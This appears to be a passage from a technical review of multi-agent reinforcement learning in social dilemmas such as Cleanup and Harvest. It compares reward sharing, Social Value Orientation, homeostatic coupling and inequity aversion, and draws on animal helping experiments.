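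In larger groups, agents must give away more of their reward to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. If an agent gives up 1 point to cooperate and the others gain 3 points in total, it loses s and gets back 3(1 − s)/(n − 1). It therefore breaks even or gains only if s is at most 3/(n + 2), which is 3/4 for two agents, 3/5 for three and 1/3 for seven.

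Agents can keep more of their own reward if they share selectively. In one three-player game from Willis and colleagues, each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. Under equal sharing, each can keep 3/5 of its reward, but if each gives a quarter to the one player that can help it and nothing to the third, all can keep 3/4. A linear program finds the best such arrangement for any payoff table. It has one constraint for each player and each combination of the others' choices, so five players require 80 constraints and twenty require over ten million. Gemp and colleagues' algorithm D3C instead learns the shares during training, but Willis and colleagues note that it may stop short of the best group outcome because it also optimizes for small transfers.

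Agents might also refuse to sign a contract. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to give way earns 4 without a contract and 3 with one.

For games like Cleanup nobody can write down the payoff table, so the same team measured the level by training. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, used seven agents in versions of Harvest and Cleanup from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. They first trained the agents on their own rewards alone, so that they started out with selfish habits, and then lowered s in stages. The group's total reward at the end of each stage, averaged over five runs, was as follows:

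| Share kept (s) | Value of another's apple relative to one's own | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. The Harvest estimate is based on a clear jump in the total. The Cleanup boundary is rough because the total rises gradually and their statistical test only marginally separates the result at 0.29 from the best (p = 0.06). Even so, the best setting in Cleanup, a relative value of one half, agrees with Guo and colleagues' result in a different implementation.

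The level also depends on where training starts. When Willis and colleagues began with agents that had learned the game alone and had no selfish habits towards others, groups whose agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. Sharing rewards did not help in a third game, in which mushrooms feed either the eater or everyone. This game turned out not to be a dilemma, because even a selfish agent did best in the long run by eating the mushrooms that feed everyone.

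### High group returns, unequal shares

Jaques and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for influencing other agents, and as a comparison they trained agents partly on one another's rewards. Each of five agents received its own reward plus a weight times the sum of the other four agents' rewards. The researchers tried weights from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both Cleanup and Harvest. At 0.85, an agent's own reward has less than a quarter of the total weight in the reward it is trained on.

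Group returns rose in both games, but the apples went to only some of the agents. In Cleanup, Jaques and colleagues found no solution in which every agent earned some reward and the group return exceeded 20, although their selfish baseline reached 89. In Harvest, they found that the group return can be very high when one agent fails to learn to pick apples, because the others then have less competition. They left such runs out of their main results.

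Newer experiments by Mohamed and colleagues show how agents divide the work. In their version of Cleanup, five agents each received their own reward plus a share of the others' average reward. Together they collected 1,530 apples, the most of any method tested. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing throughout training. The group's Nash welfare was only 70, although its average return was about 300. Nash welfare is a geometric mean that equals the average return if all agents earn the same and falls towards zero if any agent earns nothing.

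A weighted sum does not prevent such a split. If another agent's apple is worth half a point to the cleaner, it is worth that much whether the other agent has eaten none or a thousand. An agent that happens to become good at cleaning early can therefore earn most of its utility at the river and has little reason to leave.

Real transfers would reduce the inequality. After training with shared rewards, one of Willis and colleagues' agents in Cleanup only cleaned and ate no apples. At s = 0.25, each agent receives an eighth of every apple that another agent eats. If the other six had eaten equal shares of the best total, 4,613, the cleaner would have received about 577 and each of the others would have had about 673 after the transfers. With an intrinsic reward, the cleaner's share exists only in its own learning signal, so the cleaner still has no apples.

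*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* changes the sum itself. It raises each agent's expected future reward to a power ρ below 1 before weighting and adding, and then takes the corresponding root:

U = (a · own^ρ + (1 − a) · other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on the agent's own reward. With equal weights and ρ = 0.5, splitting ten apples evenly is worth 5 and giving all ten to one agent is worth 2.5, whereas a plain average gives 5 in both cases.

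The paper compares this rule with a plain average in a two-agent Cleanup where attempts to clean fail half the time. With the plain average, all ten runs ended with one agent cleaning and the other free riding. With the new rule (a = 0.3, ρ = 0.2), both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, and the group's reward was about 70% higher. Total cleaning barely increased, so the gain came mostly from cleaning more efficiently. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs. In further tests, more weight on the partner's reward increased total cleaning, while a lower ρ left the total about the same and divided it more evenly.

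### Social Value Orientation

The agents in all these groups have identical motives, and McKee and colleagues suspected that this contributes to the split into cleaners and eaters. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a measure from social psychology called Social Value Orientation, which describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express a division as an angle:

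reward angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

An agent that earns 4 while the others average 1 observes an angle of 14°. Equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that earns 1 while the others average 4 observes 76°. Each agent has a target angle and loses utility if the observed angle differs from it:

U = own reward − k · |target angle − reward angle|

where k sets the size of the penalty. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° calls for equality, and 90° means that everything should go to others. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so it is 45° whether everyone has one apple or everyone has a hundred. Strictly speaking, then, this is a preferred division, which differs from a weight on others' rewards. McKee and colleagues themselves compare their 45° agents to inequity-averse ones, and their 90° agents to those with strong reward sharing.

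Each trained population had 30 agents, and five were drawn at random for each episode. In uniform populations all agents had the same target, while in mixed ones the targets varied around an average. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. The equality score runs from 0, if one agent gets everything, to 1, if all get the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
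|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists had the highest return in HarvestPatch, but most of it went to a few agents. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, and a minority ended up specialising in eating them. The mixed population with an average of 75° had a lower return in HarvestPatch but divided it far more evenly. In Cleanup, the mixed population had more than three times the altruists' return and also divided it more evenly.

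This is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks, because McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°. The advantage in Cleanup might come entirely from a target that is strongly but not completely altruistic. Comparing mixed populations with more and less spread in their targets is a better test. In HarvestPatch, populations with more spread had a slightly higher median return when the average target was high, but in Cleanup the corresponding effect was not statistically significant.

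A follow-up, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replaced the penalty with true weights:

U = own reward · cos θ + others' average reward · sin θ

An agent weights the others' average reward the same as its own at 45°, about 1.7 times as heavily at 60° and 3.7 times as heavily at 75°. Below 0°, the agent gains from others' losses. Madhushani and colleagues trained groups with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on spatial versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. These agents learned clearly different policies in all three games, whereas four selfish agents trained together behaved much alike.

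Madhushani and colleagues then tested whether training with the mixed group better prepares a selfish agent for unfamiliar partners. They compared a selfish newcomer trained with the mixed group to one trained with the selfish group. On a scale where the best agent in each test scores 1 and the worst 0, the newcomer trained with the mixed group did slightly better in the Stag Hunt (0.876 against 0.856) but worse in Chicken (0.696 against 0.745) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.738 against 0.777). In the Stag Hunt, it had learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected, even against test partners that would have returned its cooperation. The agents it had trained with either always cooperated or always defected, whatever it did, so defecting had been the best reply to each of them.

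## Whether coupling is more than a weight on another's reward

A coupled agent seems to differ in kind from one that merely counts part of its partner's reward, because the partner's hunger becomes part of what the agent itself needs. In Yoshida and Man's version, however, the two are the same. The reward for one step is the fall in the coupled drive:

r = β[(D_own before + w · D_partner before) − (D_own after + w · D_partner after)]

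Regrouping the terms gives

r = β(D_own before − D_own after) + w · β(D_partner before − D_partner after)

The first part is the agent's own homeostatic reward, and the second is w times the homeostatic reward the partner would get for the same step. A coupling weight of w = 0.5 therefore corresponds to an α of 1/3 in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula.

The regrouping works only because the two drives are added together, and needs can be combined in other ways. Keramati and Gutkin combine an animal's needs by raising each deviation from a set point to a power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root of the sum. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the squared deviation that Yoshida and Man use in the grid. A designer could treat the partner's deficit as another of the agent's own needs and include it under the root. If only its own need counts, an agent 0.3 below its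 set point lowers its drive by 0.05 when it eats a meal worth 0.1. If the root also included a partner 0.5 below its set point, the same meal would lower the drive by only about 0.013.

The partner's hunger would then make the agent's own meal less rewarding, much as hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in one of Keramati and Gutkin's examples. A fixed weight on the partner's reward can't do this, because it leaves the reward from the agent's own meal the same whatever the partner's state. So coupling could be more than a weight on the partner's reward, but it is exactly that when the two drives are summed.

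### What the curve of the drive contributes

Coupled agents can still behave quite differently from agents with a weight on each other's apples, because a homeostatic reward differs from an apple count. Suppose an agent is holding a meal worth 0.1, its own energy is x below the set point, and its partner's is y below. With a squared drive, and leaving aside the small amount of energy that each step uses, the two options lower the coupled drive by these amounts:

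- Eating lowers it by x² − (x − 0.1)², or 0.2x − 0.01.
- Passing lowers it by w times (0.2y − 0.01).

At w = 0.5, passing is better if y is greater than 2x − 0.05. For other weights, the partner's deficit has to exceed these values:

| Agent's own deficit | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | never | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | never | 0.95 | 0.50 |

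"Never" means that the threshold is above 1, the deficit at which the grid episode ends. At w = 0.5, an agent more than 0.525 below its own set point does better to eat, even if its partner is about to fail. These figures compare single meals. A learning agent also takes later meals into account, so its thresholds may differ.

The rule depends on both agents' states, as food sharing often does in nature. *Principles of cooperation across systems* uses the term "need-based transfers" for giving that depends on the recipient's need and usually also on the giver's ability to give. In vampire bats, one of its examples, the bats in dire need are the most likely to receive blood from others.

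The squared drive also discourages overfeeding, since a meal helps a partner only if the partner is more than 0.05, or half a meal, below its set point.

An agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on its partner's apples values each one the same, however many the partner has already eaten. No weight below 1 can make the agent give up one of its own apples so that the partner gets one.

The difference comes from the curve of the drive, which makes each meal worth less than the one before, and a body alone would not produce it. If the drive were the distance from the set point, without squaring, a meal would lower it by 0.1 for any agent at least 0.1 below its set point. At w = 0.5, an agent that hungry would never feed its partner. An agent would share only when its own deficit was below 0.075. Keramati and Gutkin allow this linear drive as a special case. They make food worth more to a hungrier animal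 by choosing exponents that curve the drive upwards (n > m > 1), and they support the choice with experiments in which deprived rats worked harder for food.

### The same curve without a body

If curvature is what matters, it should have a similar effect on ordinary rewards. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to agents that have no internal state. Their formula comes from computer networking, where engineers use it to divide bandwidth among users. It turns each agent's expected return V into a utility

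V^(1 − q) / (1 − q)

or log V if q = 1, and all the agents learn to maximise the sum of these utilities. (Xu and colleagues write α for q, which has nothing to do with the prosocial weight α.) At q = 0 the agents maximise the plain total. As q grows, the sum depends more and more on whichever agent has least.

In training, this amounts to multiplying each agent's gains by 1/V^q, apart from a small constant that keeps V positive. At q = 1, a gain for an agent that expects a return of 10 counts ten times as much as the same gain for one that expects 100. At q = 2, it counts a hundred times as much. In Cleanup and Harvest, the resulting algorithms achieved higher total returns and divided rewards more fairly than the versions that maximise the plain total. The two-agent rule described earlier, which raises each agent's expected reward to a power below 1 before adding, also gives more weight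 to gains for the agent that expects less.

A drive, unlike a curved return, measures an agent's current hunger. Energy runs down, so an agent that ate well long ago is hungry again. Xu and colleagues' weights depend on the return an agent expects from the start of the episode, so an agent that will eat plenty later has a low weight even while it has nothing. Current hunger is the better guide for keeping a partner alive. But this advantage comes from the energy level running down, and a designer could get much the same from a count of recent apples in which older ones gradually stop counting, with a curved utility applied to that count and an ordinary weight on the partner's share.

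### What an observer could tell from behaviour

A coupled agent and an agent with the matching weight on another's reward have the same reward, so an observer could not tell them apart from any record of their behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) analyses the broader problem of inferring both the rewards and the weights from what agents do. Each agent in the paper receives its own reward plus a weight times the average reward of the others.

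Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching one group is not enough in general to identify its members' rewards, even if the observer already knows every weight, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and Yoshida and Man's scaling constant of 100 should act the same whether its reward is 100 times each fall in drive or a penalty equal to its current drive on every step, as long as the episode doesn't end. This follows from the rearranged sum in the first section, because 100 × (1 − 0.99) is 1.

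The observer can learn more by watching each agent with different partners. If the partners behave differently enough, the observer can determine the rewards up to a constant, even without knowing the weights. Three agents that play in pairs can be enough. In Yoshida and Man's first two tasks, however, the Partner has no actions, so swapping it for another would not change the Possessor's environment and would not meet the condition in the proof. The observer would have to pair the Possessor with partners that act.

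### A controller that plans with coupled distress

Sanyal built a coupled agent that doesn't learn, and argues that its coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus". Before each move, the agent simulates possible sequences of actions, predicts the internal state each would leave it in, and scores that state. The score has no term for the partner's welfare, so if the agent helps, it must be because of its own predicted state.

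The controller comes from an earlier paper on single agents. In it, Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, tested mechanisms inspired by theories of sentience, without claiming that any of the agents was conscious. One of these mechanisms is a feedback loop that keeps a sensory signal going after its cause has gone. Another is a "body budget", the agent's running estimate of its own energy. The social version adds a partner and goes through these steps:

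1. The agent's true energy, between 0 and 1, falls with time, movement and contact with hazards. It rises when the agent eats or receives food.
2. The agent works out its own distress, which is how far its *estimated* energy is below the set point. If the estimate is above the set point, distress is zero. It does the same for its partner.
3. It adds w times the partner's distress to its own to get the coupled distress. (Sanyal writes λ for w.)
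4. It predicts its next energy level by taking its current estimate and subtracting a constant, k₁, times the coupled distress.
5. It compares this prediction with its true energy on the next step. The difference is the prediction error.
6. It corrects its estimate by adding another constant, k₂, times the prediction error.

From the coupled distress and the prediction error, the controller calculates two summary values, both of which feed into the sensory loop. Valence is high when the agent is close to its set point, and arousal is high when the error and the demands on the body are large. The score also includes a body-budget error, which in the earlier paper is the distance between the body budget and its set point. The score for a predicted state is

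2.0 · valence − 1.2 · arousal − 0.8 · sensory signal − 0.4 · body-budget error

Sanyal used Yoshida and Man's four conditions, with the same controller, actions and planner in each.

### From eating to passing

In the simpler of Sanyal's two tasks, the agent chooses once whether to eat an item of food, pass it to its partner or do nothing. The agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. By exact calculation, the agent should switch from eating to passing at a coupling weight of about 0.91, and the simulated agents behaved accordingly. Agents without coupling ate the food and ended with an energy of 0.79, while the partner ended at 0.19. Coupled agents passed the food and ended at 0.54, with the partner at 0.44.

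A threshold of 0.91 is high for a partner with so much less energy than the agent, probably because Sanyal measures distress as the distance below the set point, without squaring it. The food gives 0.25 energy to whichever agent gets it. If the score depended only on this distress, and the meal left neither agent above its set point, the agent should switch from eating to passing at a weight of exactly 1, however hungry the partner was. Squaring the distance would lower the threshold considerably. With a set point of 0.8, for example, eating would lower the agent's squared deficit by about 0.06 and passing would lower the partner's by about 0.24, so the agent should pass the food at any weight above roughly 0.26. Coupling in Sanyal's controller therefore makes the agent willing to help, but not very sensitive to how much help the partner needs.

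The other task takes place in a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in between. The agent starts in the middle and plans ten steps ahead in an 18-step episode. Without coupling, it fetched the food, ate it and then stood idle while the partner's energy fell to 0.02. With coupling, it carried the food across the corridor and passed it over at step 9. The partner's energy ended at 0.27, and the agent's ended at 0.605, compared with 0.745 without coupling.

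Everything in these tasks is deterministic. Sanyal ran each condition with 64 random seeds to check that the outcome never changed, so a help rate of 100% means the same sequence of events repeated 64 times. The results show what this controller does in two situations, but are little evidence of how often it would help in others.

In both tasks the affective and full conditions gave identical results, whereas in Yoshida and Man's experiments affective agents fed their partner indiscriminately and only full agents timed the feeding well. Yoshida and Man's agents use the coupled quantity only during training, as part of the reward that changes the policy. Once trained, an affective agent in the grid has no input that depends on its partner's energy, so it would act the same way whether the partner was well fed or starving. Sanyal's planner instead calculates the coupled distress before every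 move, so the partner's energy can affect the decision even if the agent doesn't observe it separately.

### Cutting the connection

Sanyal also damaged the coupling in working agents, by analogy with brain lesions. One lesion switched the coupling off, and another fed the agent an incorrect value for its partner's energy. Control agents, given a sham lesion that changed nothing that mattered, kept helping. Either real lesion ended helping in both tasks, and in the corridor the partner's final energy dropped back from 0.27 to 0.02.

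The lesion with the incorrect value is more informative because it shows that the agent needs a signal about its actual partner in order to help, and that an extra number raising its distress isn't enough. This fits the suggestion that Yoshida and Man's untrained decoders kept partners alive when the decoders' output happened to rise and fall with the partner's need.

Switching the coupling off does much less to support Sanyal's claim. It removes the term w times the partner's distress, which the condition without coupling had already removed by setting w to zero. If Sanyal had added a bonus for the partner's welfare to the score and then deleted it, helping would have stopped just as abruptly, and the rest of the planner would have stayed just as intact.

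A comparable experiment on rats had a less predictable outcome, because nobody had designed the connection it interfered with. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) put a free rat in an arena with its cagemate trapped in a tube that opens only from the outside. Over 12 daily sessions, untreated rats learned to open the door. Rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, helped less, but they still opened the same kind of tube to get chocolate, so they were able to work the door. Another drug, which blocks some of the body's stress responses but doesn't reach the brain, had no effect on helping. The results suggest that the free rats had to be affected by the trapped rat's distress before they would act on it, although midazolam acts widely in the brain and may have interfered with helping in some other way.

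### When helping costs too much

Sanyal then varied the coupling weight in the corridor from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, at three levels of metabolic load. The load changes how much energy the agents use at rest and when moving, and how much they get from food. At low load, the agent rescued its partner at every weight from 0.25 upwards. The energy it spent on helping rose sharply at a weight of 1, and the measure of the pair's joint performance didn't rise steadily with the weight. At medium and high load, the agent didn't help at any weight.

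The result shows that even strong coupling doesn't guarantee help, but it doesn't show why the agent gave up. Sanyal describes a limit on what is feasible, and the agent may have had no way to rescue its partner within the ten steps it could plan. Whatever the cause, an agent with a weight on its partner's reward would face the same limit, because the weight can't lead it to help if no available plan improves the partner's state.

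Hunger reduces helping in animals too. Pozo, Milà-Guasch and colleagues (2023), in *Negative energy balance hinders prosocial helping behavior*, gave mice the chance to free a trapped cagemate. About 42% of well-fed mice helped. Restricting food made helping less common, as did artificially activating the brain cells that promote hunger.

The giving threshold in the table also rises with the agent's own deficit, but it doesn't explain this result, because it concerns who eats a particular meal, and a mouse doesn't give its cagemate food by opening a door. If the two drives were added, the reward for relieving the cagemate would be the same however hungry the helper was. A drive with both needs under one root would predict the mice's behaviour, since each need then reduces the value of satisfying the other. Effort is another possible explanation, because Pozo and colleagues also found signs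 that helping takes a lot of energy, and a hungry mouse has less energy to spare.

### Whether the partner's need is in the objective

Sanyal argues that the partner's state disturbs the agent's own homeostatic error before the agent scores its plans, rather than adding a separate welfare term. The controller is organised this way, but it calculates valence, the term with the largest weight in the score, from the prediction error and the coupled distress, which includes w times the partner's distress. Other things being equal, a plan that leaves the partner in less need therefore scores higher. A social reward that penalised the partner's distress in the score would have much the same effect. The planner is self-directed only in that all its terms have names that refer to the agent. In this respect, Sanyal's agent is no different from Yoshida and Man's.

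The partner's distress does have another effect, however, which a bonus in the score would not have. It enters the agent's prediction of its own energy in step 4, and from there it gets into the estimate that the agent corrects in step 6. Combining the two steps gives

new estimate = old estimate + k₂ · (true energy − old estimate) + k₂ · k₁ · coupled distress

as long as no value reaches its limit of 0 or 1. The middle term pulls the estimate towards the agent's true energy, as one would want. The last term pushes it up, and the push is stronger when the partner is in distress. A coupled agent with a starving partner therefore comes to believe that it has more energy than it does. This lowers its own distress and may make it readier to give food away, at some risk to itself. A bonus in the score would leave the estimate alone.

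Sanyal mainly measures helping, survival and true energy, which don't show how large this effect is. An easy test would be to hold an agent's true energy fixed, give it a hungry partner and then a fed one, and compare its estimates of its own energy. A clear difference would be much stronger evidence for Sanyal's claim than the lesions are.

A partner's distress might also affect behaviour unrelated to the partner, because it feeds into arousal and the sensory loop. In the earlier single-agent paper, Sanyal made agents touch a hazard once, removed it and recorded what they planned to do next. Agents with the body budget kept planning cautious turns for 90 steps, compared with 5 for agents that had the loop but no body budget. Sanyal has not tested whether a partner's distress has a similar aftereffect, but if it does, a coupled agent might become slow or overcautious just when its partner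 needs help.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues measured the stress hormone corticosterone in 20 free rats that had watched a trapped cagemate without being able to release it. In later sessions, the rats with the largest hormone response helped least, and those with the smallest response helped most consistently and fastest. The finding is a correlation and has several possible explanations. But a weight on another's reward could not by itself produce this pattern, because a larger weight only makes helping more attractive.

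## Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

A fixed weight on others' rewards stays the same whether an agent is ahead or behind. An inequity-averse agent loses utility both when it has more than others and when it has less. Hughes and colleagues took this motive from economics and built it into agents for Cleanup and Harvest. Aversion to having more worked well in Cleanup and aversion to having less worked well in Harvest, but each had little effect in the other game.

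### A utility from experimental economics

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) wanted a single model to explain experimental results that seemed to conflict. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. In experiments with more than 1,000 people, 73% contributed nothing in the last round. But when players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything they had.

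Fehr and Schmidt's utility for a player in a group of n is

U = own payoff − α/(n − 1) · (total by which others are ahead) − β/(n − 1) · (total by which others are behind)

Here α is the weight on disadvantageous inequity, or envy, and β is the weight on advantageous inequity, or guilt. This α is unrelated to Peysakhovich and Lerer's. Each player compares itself with every other player and ignores inequality among the others.

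Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. They also keep β below 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead of one other player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to that player. At β = 1, the same person would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, and Fehr and Schmidt consider this very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a person who is behind would be willing to give up a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

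With two players, the formula can take another form, which *Social Preferences and Cooperation* also uses:

- When ahead, U = (1 − β) · own + β · other's.
- When behind, U = (1 + α) · own − α · other's.

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) explicitly links inequity aversion to other-regarding weights. Guilt is a positive weight on the other's reward that applies only while the agent is ahead, and envy is a negative weight that applies while it is behind.

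In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting against a cooperator is worth 4 − 4β and cooperating is worth 3, so an agent with β above 1/4 prefers to cooperate. The threshold is the same for an other-regarding weight. But against a defector, a guilty agent still gets 1 for defecting and at most 0 for cooperating. Guilt therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which each agent cooperates only if it expects the other to.

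### Comparing rewards over time

The utility needs a payoff for each player, but in Cleanup and Harvest rewards arrive at different steps. If agents compared only the rewards of the current step, an agent would be ahead whenever it ate an apple and behind whenever somebody else did. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a running total for each agent, called a smoothed reward trace:

trace now = γλ · previous trace + reward now

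where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. On every step, each agent sees all the traces and receives its extrinsic reward minus the two penalties, which it calculates from the traces. The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose one of five agents has a trace of 4 and the other four have traces of 1. The first agent is ahead by 3 in each of its four comparisons, so its guilt penalty is 0.05/4 × 12 = 0.15. Each of the other agents is behind by 3 in one comparison, so its envy penalty is 5/4 × 3 = 3.75.

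Guilt can have a large effect despite its small weight, because an agent incurs the penalty again on every step until the trace fades. Suppose a trace keeps 95% of its value at each step and γ is 0.99. One apple then adds about 16.8 to the discounted sum of an agent's future traces. For an agent that stays ahead of everyone, the guilt from eating that apple is 0.05 × 16.8, or about 0.84, which leaves only 0.16 of the apple's value. If one of the others eats an apple instead, the agent's guilt falls by about 0.21. At these settings, a leading agent gains more by producing an apple for someone else than by eating one itself.

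If traces keep more than about 96% of their value per step, the guilt penalty for eating an apple exceeds the reward. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the penalties can only lower an agent's reward. When no agent eats any apples, none of them is penalized.

### Guilt works in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues compared groups of five inequity-averse agents with selfish agents that used the same learning algorithm. In guilty groups playing Cleanup, two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. This worked only when most of the group was guilty, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that guilty agents are easy to exploit. Envy didn't increase cooperation in Cleanup.

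In Harvest, making all five agents guilty brought only a small improvement. Making just one agent envious, with the other four selfish, brought a much larger one. The envious agent fined agents that overharvested, and the group learned to leave enough apples for the patches to regrow.

Each hit with a fine lowered the collective return by 51 points, which kept it far below the number of apples eaten. A fine can still raise an envious agent's utility. At α = 5, an agent that trails all four others loses 6 points of utility for each point it gives up, 1 for the point itself and 5 from extra envy. It gains 1.25 for each point taken from one agent ahead of it. Ignoring the way traces build up, giving up a point raises its utility if this closes a gap by more than 4.8 points, and a fine can close a gap of up to 50.

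Fehr and Schmidt had already shown that a single sufficiently envious enforcer can make everyone contribute in a public goods game with punishment, because its threat to punish free riders is credible. The enforcer must also feel enough guilt to contribute when the others do, though it needs less guilt if the return on contributions is higher. Without punishment, envy makes cooperation harder, because contributors resent falling behind those who give nothing.

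This helps explain why envy fails in Cleanup. When an envious agent cleans the river, others eat the apples that grow and it falls further behind. At the fading rate used above, each apple eaten by one agent that is ahead reduces the cleaner's reward by about 21 points over time through envy. Hughes and colleagues add that a fine can discourage free riding but does not make cleaning more attractive. Guilt encourages cleaning directly, because the fastest way for a leading agent to reduce its guilt is to clean and let the others catch up.

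In Harvest, guilt does not reliably discourage overharvesting. Hughes and colleagues call it a noisy signal because it depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly. An agent that picks from a dense patch may incur a guilt penalty for being ahead even though it does no damage, while an agent that is behind can take the last apple of a patch without one. There is also no guilt if all agents overharvest at the same rate. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports this outcome in Harvest with two agents. Inequity-averse agents divided the apples almost equally but left hardly any standing, and they collected slightly less than selfish agents did. The comparison used a single random seed, so the small difference may not mean much.

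### Bringing the consequences forward

Both games reward defection immediately and punish it much later, if at all. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion helps mainly by shortening this delay, like an "early warning system". A free rider in Cleanup gets ahead as soon as it eats, so guilt lowers its reward long before the river fills with waste. In Harvest, an envious agent falls behind while another is overharvesting, and it can fine that agent immediately. Neither has to learn how eating apples now affects the supply hundreds of steps later.

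In tests that delivered the intrinsic reward late, the guilt penalty no longer helped in Cleanup. In Harvest, agents policed each other effectively only when the envy penalty coincided with the overconsumption that caused it.

The experiment shows that the penalties have to come promptly, but not that inequity aversion works *because* it replaces long-term learning. Almost any reward has to come promptly, since a learner has trouble connecting a late signal to the action that caused it. A better test would be a version of the games in which the damage from defection appears within a few steps. If Hughes and colleagues are right, inequity aversion should help much less there.

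### The short-term payoff argument

Hughes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that assumes a very large group. In the short term, a cooperator gets c and a defector gets a larger payoff, d. If a fraction f of the group cooperates, the average payoff is d − f(d − c).

A defector is then ahead of the average by f(d − c), and guilt lowers its utility to

d − βf(d − c)

Cooperators are not ahead of anyone, so their payoff stays at c. Guilt has the most effect when many others cooperate, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that cooperation can then be the better choice even in the short term.

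They require only that β be positive, but cooperating is better only if βf is greater than 1. This means β itself has to be above 1, the level that Fehr and Schmidt found implausible in people. In a very large group, one agent's choice hardly changes what the others get, so a defector that switches to cooperation gives up reward just to reduce its lead.

The argument can hold once the smoothed traces are taken into account. An agent is penalized for the same apple on many steps, so a nominal β of 0.05 acts like a β of 0.84 if traces keep 95% of their value each step, and about 1.26 if they keep 97%. At 1.26, cooperation is the better choice once about 79% of the group cooperates. This agrees with the finding that guilt works only when most of the group has it.

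For envy, the argument adds fines. A cooperator earns (1 − f)(d − c) less than the average, and envy subtracts α times that gap from its payoff. Hughes and colleagues assume that cooperators respond by fining other agents, and that this lowers a defector's payoff by k times the same gap, where k is larger than α. They expect fines to fall mainly on defectors because the behaviour that keeps an agent out of the enforcer's way may itself be cooperative, as in Harvest, and because enforcers avoid hitting each other for fear of retaliation.

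Cooperation is then the better choice if (k − α)(1 − f) is greater than 1. If k exceeds α by 4, for example, cooperation is better until 75% of the group cooperates. Beyond that point there is too little envy, and so too little fining, to deter the remaining defectors. By this argument, the group will always have some defectors and keep losing reward to fining.

Guilt also works only if several agents cooperate early in training, which Hughes and colleagues say happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Envy works only if some agents defect early, so that others have someone to punish and can learn to police. Hughes and colleagues say this happens in Harvest but not in Cleanup.

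### Buttons that give and take apples

Hughes and colleagues checked what the two motives do on their own in three small games. In each, two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

- In Dictate, all the apples are in the left room. The left agent can send all those it has not yet eaten to the right room.
- In Give, the left agent starts with twice as many apples as the right one. It can add apples to the right room at no cost to itself.
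- In Take, the left agent again starts with twice as many, and the right agent can remove every apple left in the other room. It gets none of them.

A selfish agent has no reason to press any of the buttons, and the selfish learners behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than selfish ones in Give and Dictate, even though pressing it in Dictate could only reduce their own reward. Envious agents pressed the button in Take, destroying the other agent's apples without gaining anything themselves.

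A motive tied only to a partner's need would not produce that behaviour. An agent with homeostatic coupling would have a reason to destroy its partner's food only if eating more would take the partner past its set point. Envy depends on the partner's advantage, so it can make an agent harm a partner that is short of food if the agent has even less.

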